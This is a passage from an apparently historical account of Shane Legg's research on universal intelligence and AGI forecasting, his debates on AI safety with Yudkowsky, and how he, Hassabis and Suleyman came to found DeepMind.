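Sequences that only complex predictors can learn also take extremely long to compute. To show this, Legg defined a second kind of complexity, $\dot K(\omega)$, as the length of the shortest predictor that learns $\omega$. Suppose some program generates $\omega$ and, from some point on, always writes the $n$-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. By Lemma 5.5.2, $\dot K(\omega)$ is then below a constant that is the same for all such sequences, because one fixed predictor can learn them all.

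This predictor uses brute force. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It then predicts the next bit with the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. After only 100 bits this would take about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps, so the method is useless in practice. But it shows that the need for complex predictors comes from sequences that nobody could generate for long.

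Legg therefore proposed aiming to predict sequences that take limited computing resources to produce. If only the sequences were limited, the brute-force predictor would trivially solve the problem, so one would also have to limit the predictor's resources and ask how quickly it learns. He expected this to be much harder to analyse, and he left open how best to describe the right class of sequences. The diagonal argument still applies. Flipping a bit takes very little computation, so a predictor with a time limit will fail on some sequence that takes hardly any longer to produce than its own guesses.

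Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026:

- Leshem constructed a computable predictor whose average error is, in the long run, no worse than that of any primitive-recursive rival. These are programs whose loops all have limits set in advance, so they always finish. Running them may still take astronomically long.
- *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives fast predictors for highly repetitive sequences, a much smaller class.
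- *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that only approximate the ideal, including neural networks trained on the output of short programs. For infinitely many processes $\mu$, an approximation error of size $\eta$ leads to a prediction error of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, which doubles with every extra bit of complexity.

These results support Legg's choice of direction, but they also show how much generality a predictor loses when it has to be fast.

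### Scaling the theory down

Researchers had already made a few attempts to make AIXI practical. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is computable because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it still needs impossibly large resources. Jan Poland and Hutter produced a usable program by restricting it to two-player games with two choices per player and having it look only eight rounds ahead.

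Chapter 6 began as another such attempt and became an improvement to temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For each state of the environment, the method keeps an estimate $V$ of the discounted future reward. In its simplest form, when the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it changes the estimate as follows:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

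Here $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 3 and the discount is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17. People had to find a good learning rate by experiment. If it is too high, the estimates never settle, and if it is too low, learning is slow.

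Hutter had derived a replacement for the learning rate in unpublished handwritten notes. Legg checked the derivations, picked the most promising one, and programmed and tested it. It starts from the squared difference between the estimated and actual future rewards, and finds the estimates that make this as small as possible. Since the future rewards are still unknown, the current estimates stand in for them. The result is the usual update, in a version that also corrects recently visited states, but with $\alpha$ replaced by

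$$\beta = \frac{1}{N(s') - \gamma E(s')}\cdot\frac{N(s')}{N(s)}.$$

$N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, giving older visits less weight if the environment may change. $E(s)$ is a similar count in which old visits fade faster. If the agent has visited $s$ ten times and $s'$ a hundred times, the estimate for $s'$ is probably more reliable, so the second fraction makes the step ten times larger. The authors said they had no clear intuition for the first fraction.

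In *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, Hutter and Legg (2008) tested the rule on a chain of 51 states, a random network of 50 states, a chain whose rewards changed every 5,000 steps, and a small grid where wind pushed the agent off course. The rule generally did as well as or better than standard methods they had tuned by hand. On the grid, it started slightly more slowly than one of these methods but finished ahead, using about 1.7 times as much computation per step.

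The rule was a real but small advance. These worlds had so few states that a separate estimate could be stored for each one, and Legg had no proof that the estimates would always converge to the right values. He also acknowledged that the equations no longer looked much like AIXI.

In the final chapter, Legg suggested that a breakthrough might be more likely to start with a new algorithm than with scaling AIXI down. Somebody might discover an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence, then derive a natural measure of complexity from how it works. Artificial neural networks or another existing technique might also suddenly improve. He saw no way to estimate how likely any of this was.

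### Copying the brain

Legg gave more space to simulating the brain, the route closest to Hassabis's training in neuroscience. The main difficulty was that no instrument could record exactly which neurons were firing and when across a sizeable area of the brain, while also showing how they were connected. But Legg argued that researchers could simulate the brain without understanding the whole system. If they reproduced the basic units and their connections accurately enough, the behaviour of the whole should follow.

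He also thought much of the brain was irrelevant to the task. Large parts control breathing, hunger, sleep and other bodily functions. People without a cerebellum, which helps control movement and timing, can still think and feel. The key parts were the neocortex, the brain's layered outer sheet, and its connections with two smaller structures, the thalamus and the hippocampus.

The neocortex handles vision, hearing, language and planning, yet it has much the same six-layer structure almost everywhere. This suggests that one learning mechanism does all these jobs and adapts to whatever information it receives. Legg cited an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area and signals from the ears went to the visual area. Each area learned to process its new input, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism but doesn't show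 what the mechanism is.

Legg also estimated how much computing power a simulation would need. The human cortex has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second. This gives

$$10^{14} \times 100 = 10^{16}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

The fastest supercomputer in 2008 performed about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and Legg expected machines ten times faster within a few years. He called his estimate of the brain's computation crude. It counts each signal at a synapse as one operation, and researchers disagreed about whether the true requirement was much higher or lower. He wrote that if it was 100 times higher, a powerful enough computer would take ten years to arrive.

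Legg was still pursuing this route in the year DeepMind began. In March 2010 he gave a seminar in Oxford, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, and argued that the brain's structure offered useful design ideas for AGI. He hadn't dropped the theory, though. The outline of another of his talks, posted on the events site Upcoming, included both a computable approximation of AIXI and what AI designers could learn from the brain.

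### Evolving intelligence

Natural evolution produced intelligence, but it took billions of years. Legg saw two ways to shorten the process. First, evolution took about three billion years to get from the first simple cells, which appeared roughly four billion years ago, to multicellular life, and programmers could skip that stage by giving their agents virtual bodies. Second, artificial evolution could select for intelligence directly, whereas natural evolution selects for spreading genes, which intelligence helps with only in some circumstances.

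This would require a way to score intelligence, and Legg proposed his universal measure. Because the measure gives simple environments the most weight, he advised testing agents on extremely trivial problems first, such as recognising basic patterns. Harder problems would be added gradually as the agents improved, and the agents would be retested on the easier ones to keep their abilities general. The plan uses the theory to test agents, but their design can come from somewhere else.

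Legg didn't know how well the measure would work for evolving intelligent agents, and nobody had tried it. Evolution makes progress only if small improvements in design usually raise the score. There was also no agreement on whether to evolve neural networks, computer programs or something else. And if selection is too strong, the population soon consists of close relatives of the best agent, and progress stops. Legg and Hutter had worked on this problem with methods that keep agents with a wide range of scores in the population.

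Legg suggested combining approaches by starting with a model of the neocortex and letting evolution adjust it. Even a partly wrong model might be close enough to a working design to make the search far easier. He still thought a lack of computing power could be the biggest obstacle. As one remedy, he proposed a worldwide network of volunteers' computers, like the one that had already given more than two million years of computing time to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

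## When did Legg expect human-level AI, and how dangerous did he think it would be?

Legg has expected human-level AI in the second half of the 2020s since about the turn of the century. In 2011 he also called it the greatest risk of the century, but he could not say how likely it was to end in disaster. His main forecasts are these:

| Date | What he forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| About 1999–2001 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
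| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Peak 2025, expected value 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 |
| Mid-2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Peak 2025, mean 2028 |
| December 2011 | "Proto-AGI" | Within eight years |
| 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Full AGI" | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

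### Where the date came from

Legg got the idea for his forecast from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he formed his view around 2001, after reading the book, but on his blog he had dated the forecast to 1999.

Kurzweil convinced Legg that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would then become more and more valuable, so people would probably find them. Better algorithms would make computers and data more useful, which would attract more investment. During the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and Legg thought this would eventually lead to AGI.

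This describes what happened rather well, but it is a recollection from 2023. Legg (2009) set out his reasons at the time in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, where he wrote about computers and the brain but did not mention the growth of data.

In that post he plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years. He predicted about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020, a speed first reached on the standard test in 2022. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

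Legg was by then working among neuroscientists at University College London, and what he learned there encouraged him. The brain appeared to use a form of temporal difference learning, the method he had worked on in his thesis. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of it. The cortex was harder to understand, and he doubted research on it would help AGI for at least five years, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models good enough to take the cortex's place. Large generative models did arrive at about that time, though they came from a type of neural network he had not listed.

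Someone could have made this forecast from the same trends without knowing about AIXI or the universal intelligence measure.

In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before putting 90% on an 18-year window. Shulman gave Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an example. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he found cognitive science shaky and speculative. He said the few people he had asked who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends gave estimates like his, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

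Another critic, the blog Al Fin, argued in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so researchers looking for the right algorithm had no model to copy. Shulman's objection seems stronger because it doesn't require a theory of the mind. Legg was far from the consensus. In one earlier survey, 26 contributors to a report on emerging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. Experts polled in 2012–13 were closer to him. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects such forecasts, their median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2022, four years later than Legg's.

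### Do the numbers fit together?

Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so that waiting twice as long as the median is as likely as waiting less than half as long is on the other side. More exactly, the chance of a wait over twice the median equals the chance of a wait under half the median. The waiting time can't be negative, and there is a long tail of late dates. If the bell curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

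$$\text{peak} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

The peak always comes before the median, and the median before the mean.

The peak of Legg's distribution is 15 years after the start of 2010, and the mean is 18 years after. Dividing the mean by the peak gives $e^{1.5\sigma^2} = 1.2$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.35. The median is then about 17 years, or early 2027. The shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability runs from 2018 to about 2037. Legg gave 2018 to 2036, so the figures in his 2009 post are closely consistent.

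In 2011, Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts about AI, asked Legg for the years by which he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, which are 6.5, 16.5 and 38.5 years from the middle of 2011. These intervals also fit a log-normal distribution quite well, but a much wider one, with $\sigma$ at about 0.69, a peak near 2022 and a mean near 2032.

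On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, with a peak of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Those numbers imply a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2021, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2036. This is consistent with his answers to Kruel about the middle of the distribution but not about its tail. The blog forecast left about a 10% chance that human-level AI would come after 2036, while his answers to Kruel imply more than 25%. Both forecasts assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would happen, so that assumption can't explain the difference. He may simply have given Kruel round numbers without calculating them from the distribution. The wider range implied by his answers to Kruel is easier to defend against Shulman's objection.

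### From "human level" to "minimal AGI"

In 2009, Legg's probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI had a mean of 2028. By 2023, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He told Patel that he expected somebody to say in 2029 that he had been wrong, and pointed out that he had only said 50%.

Even an unchanged forecast gives different odds for the same date as time passes, because the years in which AGI failed to arrive have to be removed. Updated this way in the autumn of 2023, Legg's 2009 distribution gives about a 49% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, almost exactly what he told Patel. By December 2025, the same calculation gives only about 34%. Legg still said 50%, so either he had become more optimistic or he was forecasting something easier.

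Some evidence suggests an easier target. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported Legg's December 2025 conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. If minimal AGI comes in 2028 and full AGI follows three to six years later, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034.

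In 2009 Legg had written only "roughly human level", which could mean the level of a typical person or the whole human range. He has kept to his forecast if he meant the first, but if he meant the second, it has slipped by several years, though it would still fall within his original 90% interval. The definition he gave Patel in 2023, a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do, is already close to minimal AGI, so the new term mostly named a standard he had already chosen. AIgazine reported, in an undated article, that he repeated the 50% figure while hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI.

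Legg also told Patel that he would recognise a system as AGI if it matched people on a very broad set of tests and a team of people then tried and failed to find an ordinary cognitive task it couldn't do. In late 2026 the leading systems did not clearly meet this standard. They could do research mathematics and long programming jobs, which are beyond most people, but were still unreliable at some things most people find easy. They had reached part of "full AGI" before completing the minimal kind, which a single scale from minimal to full doesn't allow for. Even so, 2028 was by then an ordinary forecast for AGI, and some forecasters expected it sooner.

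The forecast of a proto-AGI has a clearer result. In a December 2011 post, Legg expected that within eight years there would be an impressive system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities separately, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It used a single network to caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's forecast was therefore at least two years too early. Perhaps nobody had tried very hard to build such a combination by 2019, since separate systems were more useful, but Legg was predicting what people would build, so he needed to take that into account.

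### What the thesis says about danger

Legg headed section 7.3, the last of his thesis, with the question "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" He argued that the subject deserved serious work straight away, but did not answer yes or no.

Legg argued that no route to intelligent machines was certain to succeed, but it was not obvious that all would fail, and success would have enormous effects. He expected that once somebody had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a larger and more powerful one would soon follow. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

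Legg drew on universal AI to explain how powerful a superintelligent machine would be, though he had not used it to estimate his dates. People dominate the Earth through their intelligence, not their size, strength or speed. By his definition of intelligence, a superintelligent machine would be able to achieve a vast range of goals, which he thought would come close to absolute power. He wrote that power is neither good nor evil, but that it "amplifies intention". Such a machine might bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

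Legg argued for starting early because he thought ethics moves more slowly than technology. People had debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and many still rejected them. If society waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, it would have no time to think the issues through. He therefore thought that even a small chance of their arrival in the foreseeable future justified preparing.

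In section 7.3 of his thesis, Legg neither estimates the risk nor explains how a machine might come to do harm. He also doesn't argue there that intelligent machines would resist being switched off, although some summaries credit the thesis with that argument. He did note that Nick Hay, a doctoral student, was examining whether AIXI could help people study the safety of intelligent machines.

### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

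Kruel asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to lead to human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually and technology would probably play a part, but that this might take a million years. When he gave the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

Kruel had asked about AI that was "badly done", so this may not be Legg's overall probability of doom, though people sometimes treat it that way. If Legg accepted that condition, his overall estimate would have been lower, and how much lower depends on how likely he thought people were to build AI badly. His answer does not make this clear. The tenfold range is the more informative part of his answer, because he gave much more precise numbers for the date.

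Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently, and he did not expect anyone to design one to make people suffer. He was unsure whether there would be an intelligence explosion. He thought the team that understood the first human-level machine would probably scale it up before it began to improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast, or it might stall because extra computing power added too little intelligence.

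Legg nevertheless called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought too few people were aware of the danger, but also that more awareness could backfire. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they try to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. People did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One possible reply is that people can study a family of designs and establish which are safe without building any.

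### The argument with Yudkowsky

Legg had already argued this point publicly with Eliezer Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2008, a few months after defending his thesis. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Legg had called perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI. Yudkowsky wanted "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would stay good for humanity however intelligent it became.

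Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that he had once planned to build AGI as fast as possible. In late 2002 he realised that his early designs, so far as they were coherent, would have been disastrous. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk, but good arguments would not have saved anyone. He decided not to build anything until he positively knew that it was safe. He wrote that other AGI researchers took the possibility of losing a race very seriously, but that killing everyone by mistake did not feel real to them.

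Legg replied in the comments that solving safety first and building AGI afterwards was risky. He argued that researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important problems. He also thought they would take longer than whoever built the first powerful AGI, so their solution would come too late.

Yudkowsky answered that safety was not a separate module to add to a design, and that Friendly AI was AGI research with most possible designs ruled out as unstable. Legg thought this made matters worse, because a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer available methods while many others worked on the easier version. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought AGI safety was a crazy idea, so the first to build AGI might well be somebody who had ignored it. He would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted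 to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because he thought later ones were unlikely to matter as much.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that a little more safety might be worth nothing. Suppose someone has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key. Finding ten more before the deadline doesn't open the lock, because the 40 still missing have about a trillion possible combinations. Nesov argued that human values are so complex that a machine built without a real understanding of the problem would miss them, however hard its makers tried. In his view, a plan known to have a 1% chance of working would already count as a design for Friendly AI, and would be worth using if the alternative was near-certain doom.

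Yudkowsky endorsed this reply. Legg asked for a concrete example in which one should *not* maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. He also used Yudkowsky's own language against him, arguing that if somebody else launched the first AGI, nature would kill the people committed to Friendly AI just the same.

### Why this was a reason to build

Legg's argument depends heavily on his dates, because there might be time to finish the theory of Friendly AI first if AGI were a century away, but probably not if AGI was likely by about 2025. He made this connection in a talk in London on 31 October 2009, which the futurist David Wood summarised two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). Legg supposed that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI and some would get access to the largest supercomputers, but there would still be no practical theory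 of Friendly AI.

If the first AGI will come soon and its safety depends on who builds it, a person who cares about safety has a reason to try to build it first, or at least to work with whoever does. In a 2009 blog post about how to fund safe AGI, Legg called a single, tightly constrained design effort an almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making the leading design as safe as possible once a team came close to building AGI.

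Some invented numbers illustrate what the argument requires. Suppose that humanity has a 30% chance of surviving if a careful group builds AGI first and a 10% chance if a careless one does, and that a careful group which joins the race has a 20% chance of winning. Joining then raises the overall chance of survival from 10% to 14%. But if joining also makes everyone hurry, and the chance of surviving a careless winner falls to 5%, the overall chance is 10% again, the same as if the careful group had stayed out. Legg's critics Nesov and Yudkowsky denied that a merely careful builder would do much better than a careless one, so for them the gain was close to zero even without the added hurry.

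Legg's comments in 2008 did not address the downside of making everyone hurry. When Patel raised it in 2023, Legg said that DeepMind had accelerated AI capabilities, perhaps "a bit", but that many advances would have come before long anyway. He found it very hard to judge what would have happened without the company.

Yudkowsky's alternative had its own weakness, which was that it gave no way to stop others from building AGI. He hoped that anyone clever enough to build it would also be clever enough to see the danger and stop. He called this the last thread on which humanity's doom hung. A later commenter replied that intelligent people can have different values, and that institutions can push them to act against their own. Oil executives, for example, are capable people who accept high risks to others. If that is right, Yudkowsky could not count on the other builders to stop, which was Legg's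 reason for not leaving the first AGI to them.

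## How did the three founders come to make general intelligence a company's goal?

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. By then, each had independently made building artificial general intelligence (AGI) his goal. Legg had a mathematical theory of intelligence and argued that careful people should try to build AGI before careless people did. Hassabis had run a company and planned to copy the brain's algorithms. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, became the third founder in 2010.

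Few documents survive from those years, and much of the story comes from interviews the founders gave after DeepMind became famous. Where the interviews conflict with the older documents, the documents are more trustworthy.

### Hassabis's games and neuroscience

Hassabis came to AI through games. Hodson (2019) reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis learned chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age. As his play improved, he wondered whether a computer could learn from experience as he had. In his teens he programmed *Theme Park*, a game about running an amusement park, which sold millions of copies. He told Fast Company Middle East that the game reacted to how each person played, and that children sent in screenshots of parks he hadn't known were possible.

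In the summer of 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. The next year he founded a games studio, Elixir. Its main project was *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation with a large population of individual characters. His design was too ambitious for the computers of the time, and Elixir eventually released a much smaller version. He closed the studio in April 2005.

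He then began a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL. His best-known study found that people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus also had trouble imagining new experiences. This suggests that the brain uses some of the same machinery to remember and to imagine, putting together pieces of past experience. An AI might be designed to do something similar, storing what has happened to it and recombining the pieces to work out what could happen next. Hodson adds that Australian researchers questioned the study's findings in 2018.

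Hassabis explained this change of career in The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (August 2010). He said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI, and that it would have been "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He was describing the decision five years later, perhaps in words he had picked up since, but he did leave games for neuroscience in 2005, four years before he met Legg.

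### Legg at the Gatsby Unit

Legg came to the Gatsby Unit as a postdoctoral researcher under Peter Dayan, who had helped to connect temporal difference learning with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Dopamine release seems to follow the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and temporal difference learning uses the same kind of gap to correct its estimates.

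In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that the brain had a "fairly sensible looking AGI design". He expected neuroscience to supply hints about which designs could work rather than a complete blueprint. The brain's use of reinforcement learning, for example, suggested that the method was relevant to AGI, though many people had told him it had nothing to do with it. Another hint was that the brain seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and relying on values it had already learned. Legg thought that such hints shrink the space of possible designs exponentially. If each one ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten would leave about one in a thousand.

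Sebastian Mallaby says in his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, that Hassabis and Legg bonded at a lecture in 2009. Legg gave at least two relevant talks that year, one at the Gatsby Unit about the singularity (the idea that machines will become superintelligent and transform the world) and a public one at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. Legg's post and the contemporary notices of the Birkbeck talk don't mention Hassabis, so the lecture Mallaby means could be either of these or neither.

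The Birkbeck talk is still the best record of what Legg was thinking when the partnership began. The outline in Upcoming (2009) started with what intelligence is and how to formalise it, then moved to Solomonoff induction, AIXI and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that uses a fast sequence predictor and random search over possible futures. It then turned to the brain and ended with whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

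About 50 people attended, according to Wood. Legg told them that MC-AIXI could already learn tic-tac-toe, paper-scissors-rock, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man. Nobody had programmed it with good strategies for any of these games. It was starting on draughts, and chess would be next. His later slides covered restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network, and the brain's system for learning from reward. Researchers had begun breeding genetically modified mice in which they could switch parts of that system on and off.

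A year before DeepMind existed, Legg gave a talk that combined general learning from reward, games, neural networks, brain science and safety. He had by then spent much of the year among neuroscientists, possibly including Hassabis, so the combination may not have been entirely his own idea.

### Suleyman, and the choice of a company

Suleyman left Oxford at 19 and helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He later worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that dealt with social conflicts. According to Mallaby, Hassabis proposed the idea of DeepMind to him over a game of poker.

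Hassabis and Suleyman had a shared interest that predated DeepMind. Hodson reports that Hassabis had once told Suleyman that the world needed huge simulations to solve its hardest social problems, an ambition that also lay behind *Republic*. When Suleyman left DeepMind for Google, Hassabis (2019) wrote a farewell message, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, calling him a serial entrepreneur who had played a key role in getting the company off the ground. Farewell messages tend to be generous, but the description fits Suleyman's background. The reviewer in *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, thinks Suleyman never really believed in the grander vision of superintelligence. Whether or not that is fair, his experience was with institutions and people who needed help, so he probably had more influence on what DeepMind would use AI for than on what kind of AI it would build.

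Legg's comments under his December 2009 post suggest one reason the founders started a company rather than a university research group. He wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks. A university group would have had to win grants and jobs from those same academics, while a company had to convince only a few investors.

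Both men had also worked in business. Legg had been a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before he returned to academia in 2003. Hassabis had run his game studio, Elixir, for seven years. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that he thought Hassabis had founded the studio simply to learn how to manage one. Hassabis's business model for DeepMind was to design games to pay for its research.

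DeepMind was a single laboratory with a shared research programme, closer to what Hassabis had in mind than to Legg's 2009 proposal for a parent organisation with rival teams.

### The 2010 Singularity Summit

In August 2010, Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on "Universal measures of intelligence" and joined a panel on narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher.

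According to Hodson, Hassabis told the audience at his talk that researchers had tried two approaches to AGI. Some had written down rules for thinking, but he believed the brain's way of working was too subtle for that. Others were copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He proposed looking for the brain's algorithms instead, and gave the example of evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

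He had been blunter in his interview with The Kurzweil Library, where he said that copying the brain was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. By then Legg, too, was looking to machine learning for a substitute for the cortex. If either man was right, a company that hoped for AGI within a couple of decades could not rely on fully simulating the brain.

In their two talks, Legg explained how to measure general intelligence and Hassabis explained how to build it. In the interview, Hassabis described his plan as research at UCL and did not mention a company, but according to Hodson, the name DeepMind and a blue logo appeared on his opening slide. This was DeepMind's first public appearance.

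### The first investors

Hassabis had come mainly to meet Thiel. He says in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to get Thiel's attention with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky introduced the two men and that the meeting took place at a party in Thiel's house. Mallaby gave a slightly different account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, saying that Hassabis first caught Thiel's interest at the conference by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and made the real pitch at Thiel's house the next day.

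Hassabis offered Thiel a company that would build AGI, with no product in sight. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the total raised as £2 million. Mallaby says that Thiel's side received half the company for its money. He considers the price ridiculously low, but Hassabis had nobody else to turn to.

Thiel had his own reasons to be interested. At the previous year's summit he had said he most feared that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He also liked unfashionable bets. According to Shortform (2026), a site that summarises books and podcasts, Mallaby credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, with championing the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more. *Book review*, a post on the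 forum LessWrong, reports that he found the company too expensive and AI too mainstream, though the reviewer is baffled by the second reason.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had begun to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, was another early investor. He has said he invested in AI companies to stay close to their work and argue for safety from the inside.

Elon Musk invested later. He met Hassabis around 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and the two had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had never thought of this danger, and that he soon invested so that he could be closer to the people creating the technology. The goal of building AGI attracted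 money from both investors, although Thiel worried that it would come too late and Musk that it would end in catastrophe.

Hodson dates DeepMind's official founding to 15 November 2010, while other accounts give September. The name refers to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), neuroscience, and Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

### When did "solve intelligence" become the mission?

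DeepMind's best-known slogan is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson wrote in 2019 that this had been the mission statement since 2010. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that he had pitched both steps to venture capitalists in 2010 and that they were "quite confused". The slogan was in public use by the mid-2010s, but the evidence that it dates from 2010 consists of these later accounts.

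The surviving words from 2010 come close to the slogan. In August, Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that he wanted to find the algorithms that the brain uses to solve "the problems we need to solve to get to AGI". He spoke of solving several problems rather than one, and he didn't mention using the result for everything else. He may well have used the slogan in private pitches that year. The official wording also varied later. In his 2019 post, Hassabis described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself".

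The first step in DeepMind's slogan, to solve intelligence, fits Legg's thesis, which reduces the many meanings of intelligence to a single quantity. The second step, to use intelligence to solve everything else, fits it too, since a machine that could achieve goals in almost any environment would be useful for almost any problem. But Hassabis had wanted to solve social problems by simulation well before he met Legg, so the slogan isn't evidence that he took the idea from universal AI.

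### Where each part of the goal came from

Legg had defined generality exactly, as success across all computable environments, but the founders used the more familiar standard of human ability. Metz and colleagues describe the founders' aim as a machine that could do anything the brain could do, and Fast Company Middle East describes it as algorithms that could at least match human cognitive ability. This standard is closer to what Goertzel and others in AGI circles were discussing at the time. Legg belonged to those circles, and the Millicosm reviewer credits him with popularising the term AGI, so he is still the most likely person to have brought this framing into the company, though most of it doesn't depend on his mathematics.

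The link to Legg's theory is stronger for learning from reward. AIXI is by definition an agent that seeks reward, and Legg had published on reinforcement learning before he came to London. Hodson traces DeepMind's interest in the method to Hassabis's fascination with games and neuroscience. However, in the August 2010 interview Hassabis talked about knowledge and concepts and did not mention reward.

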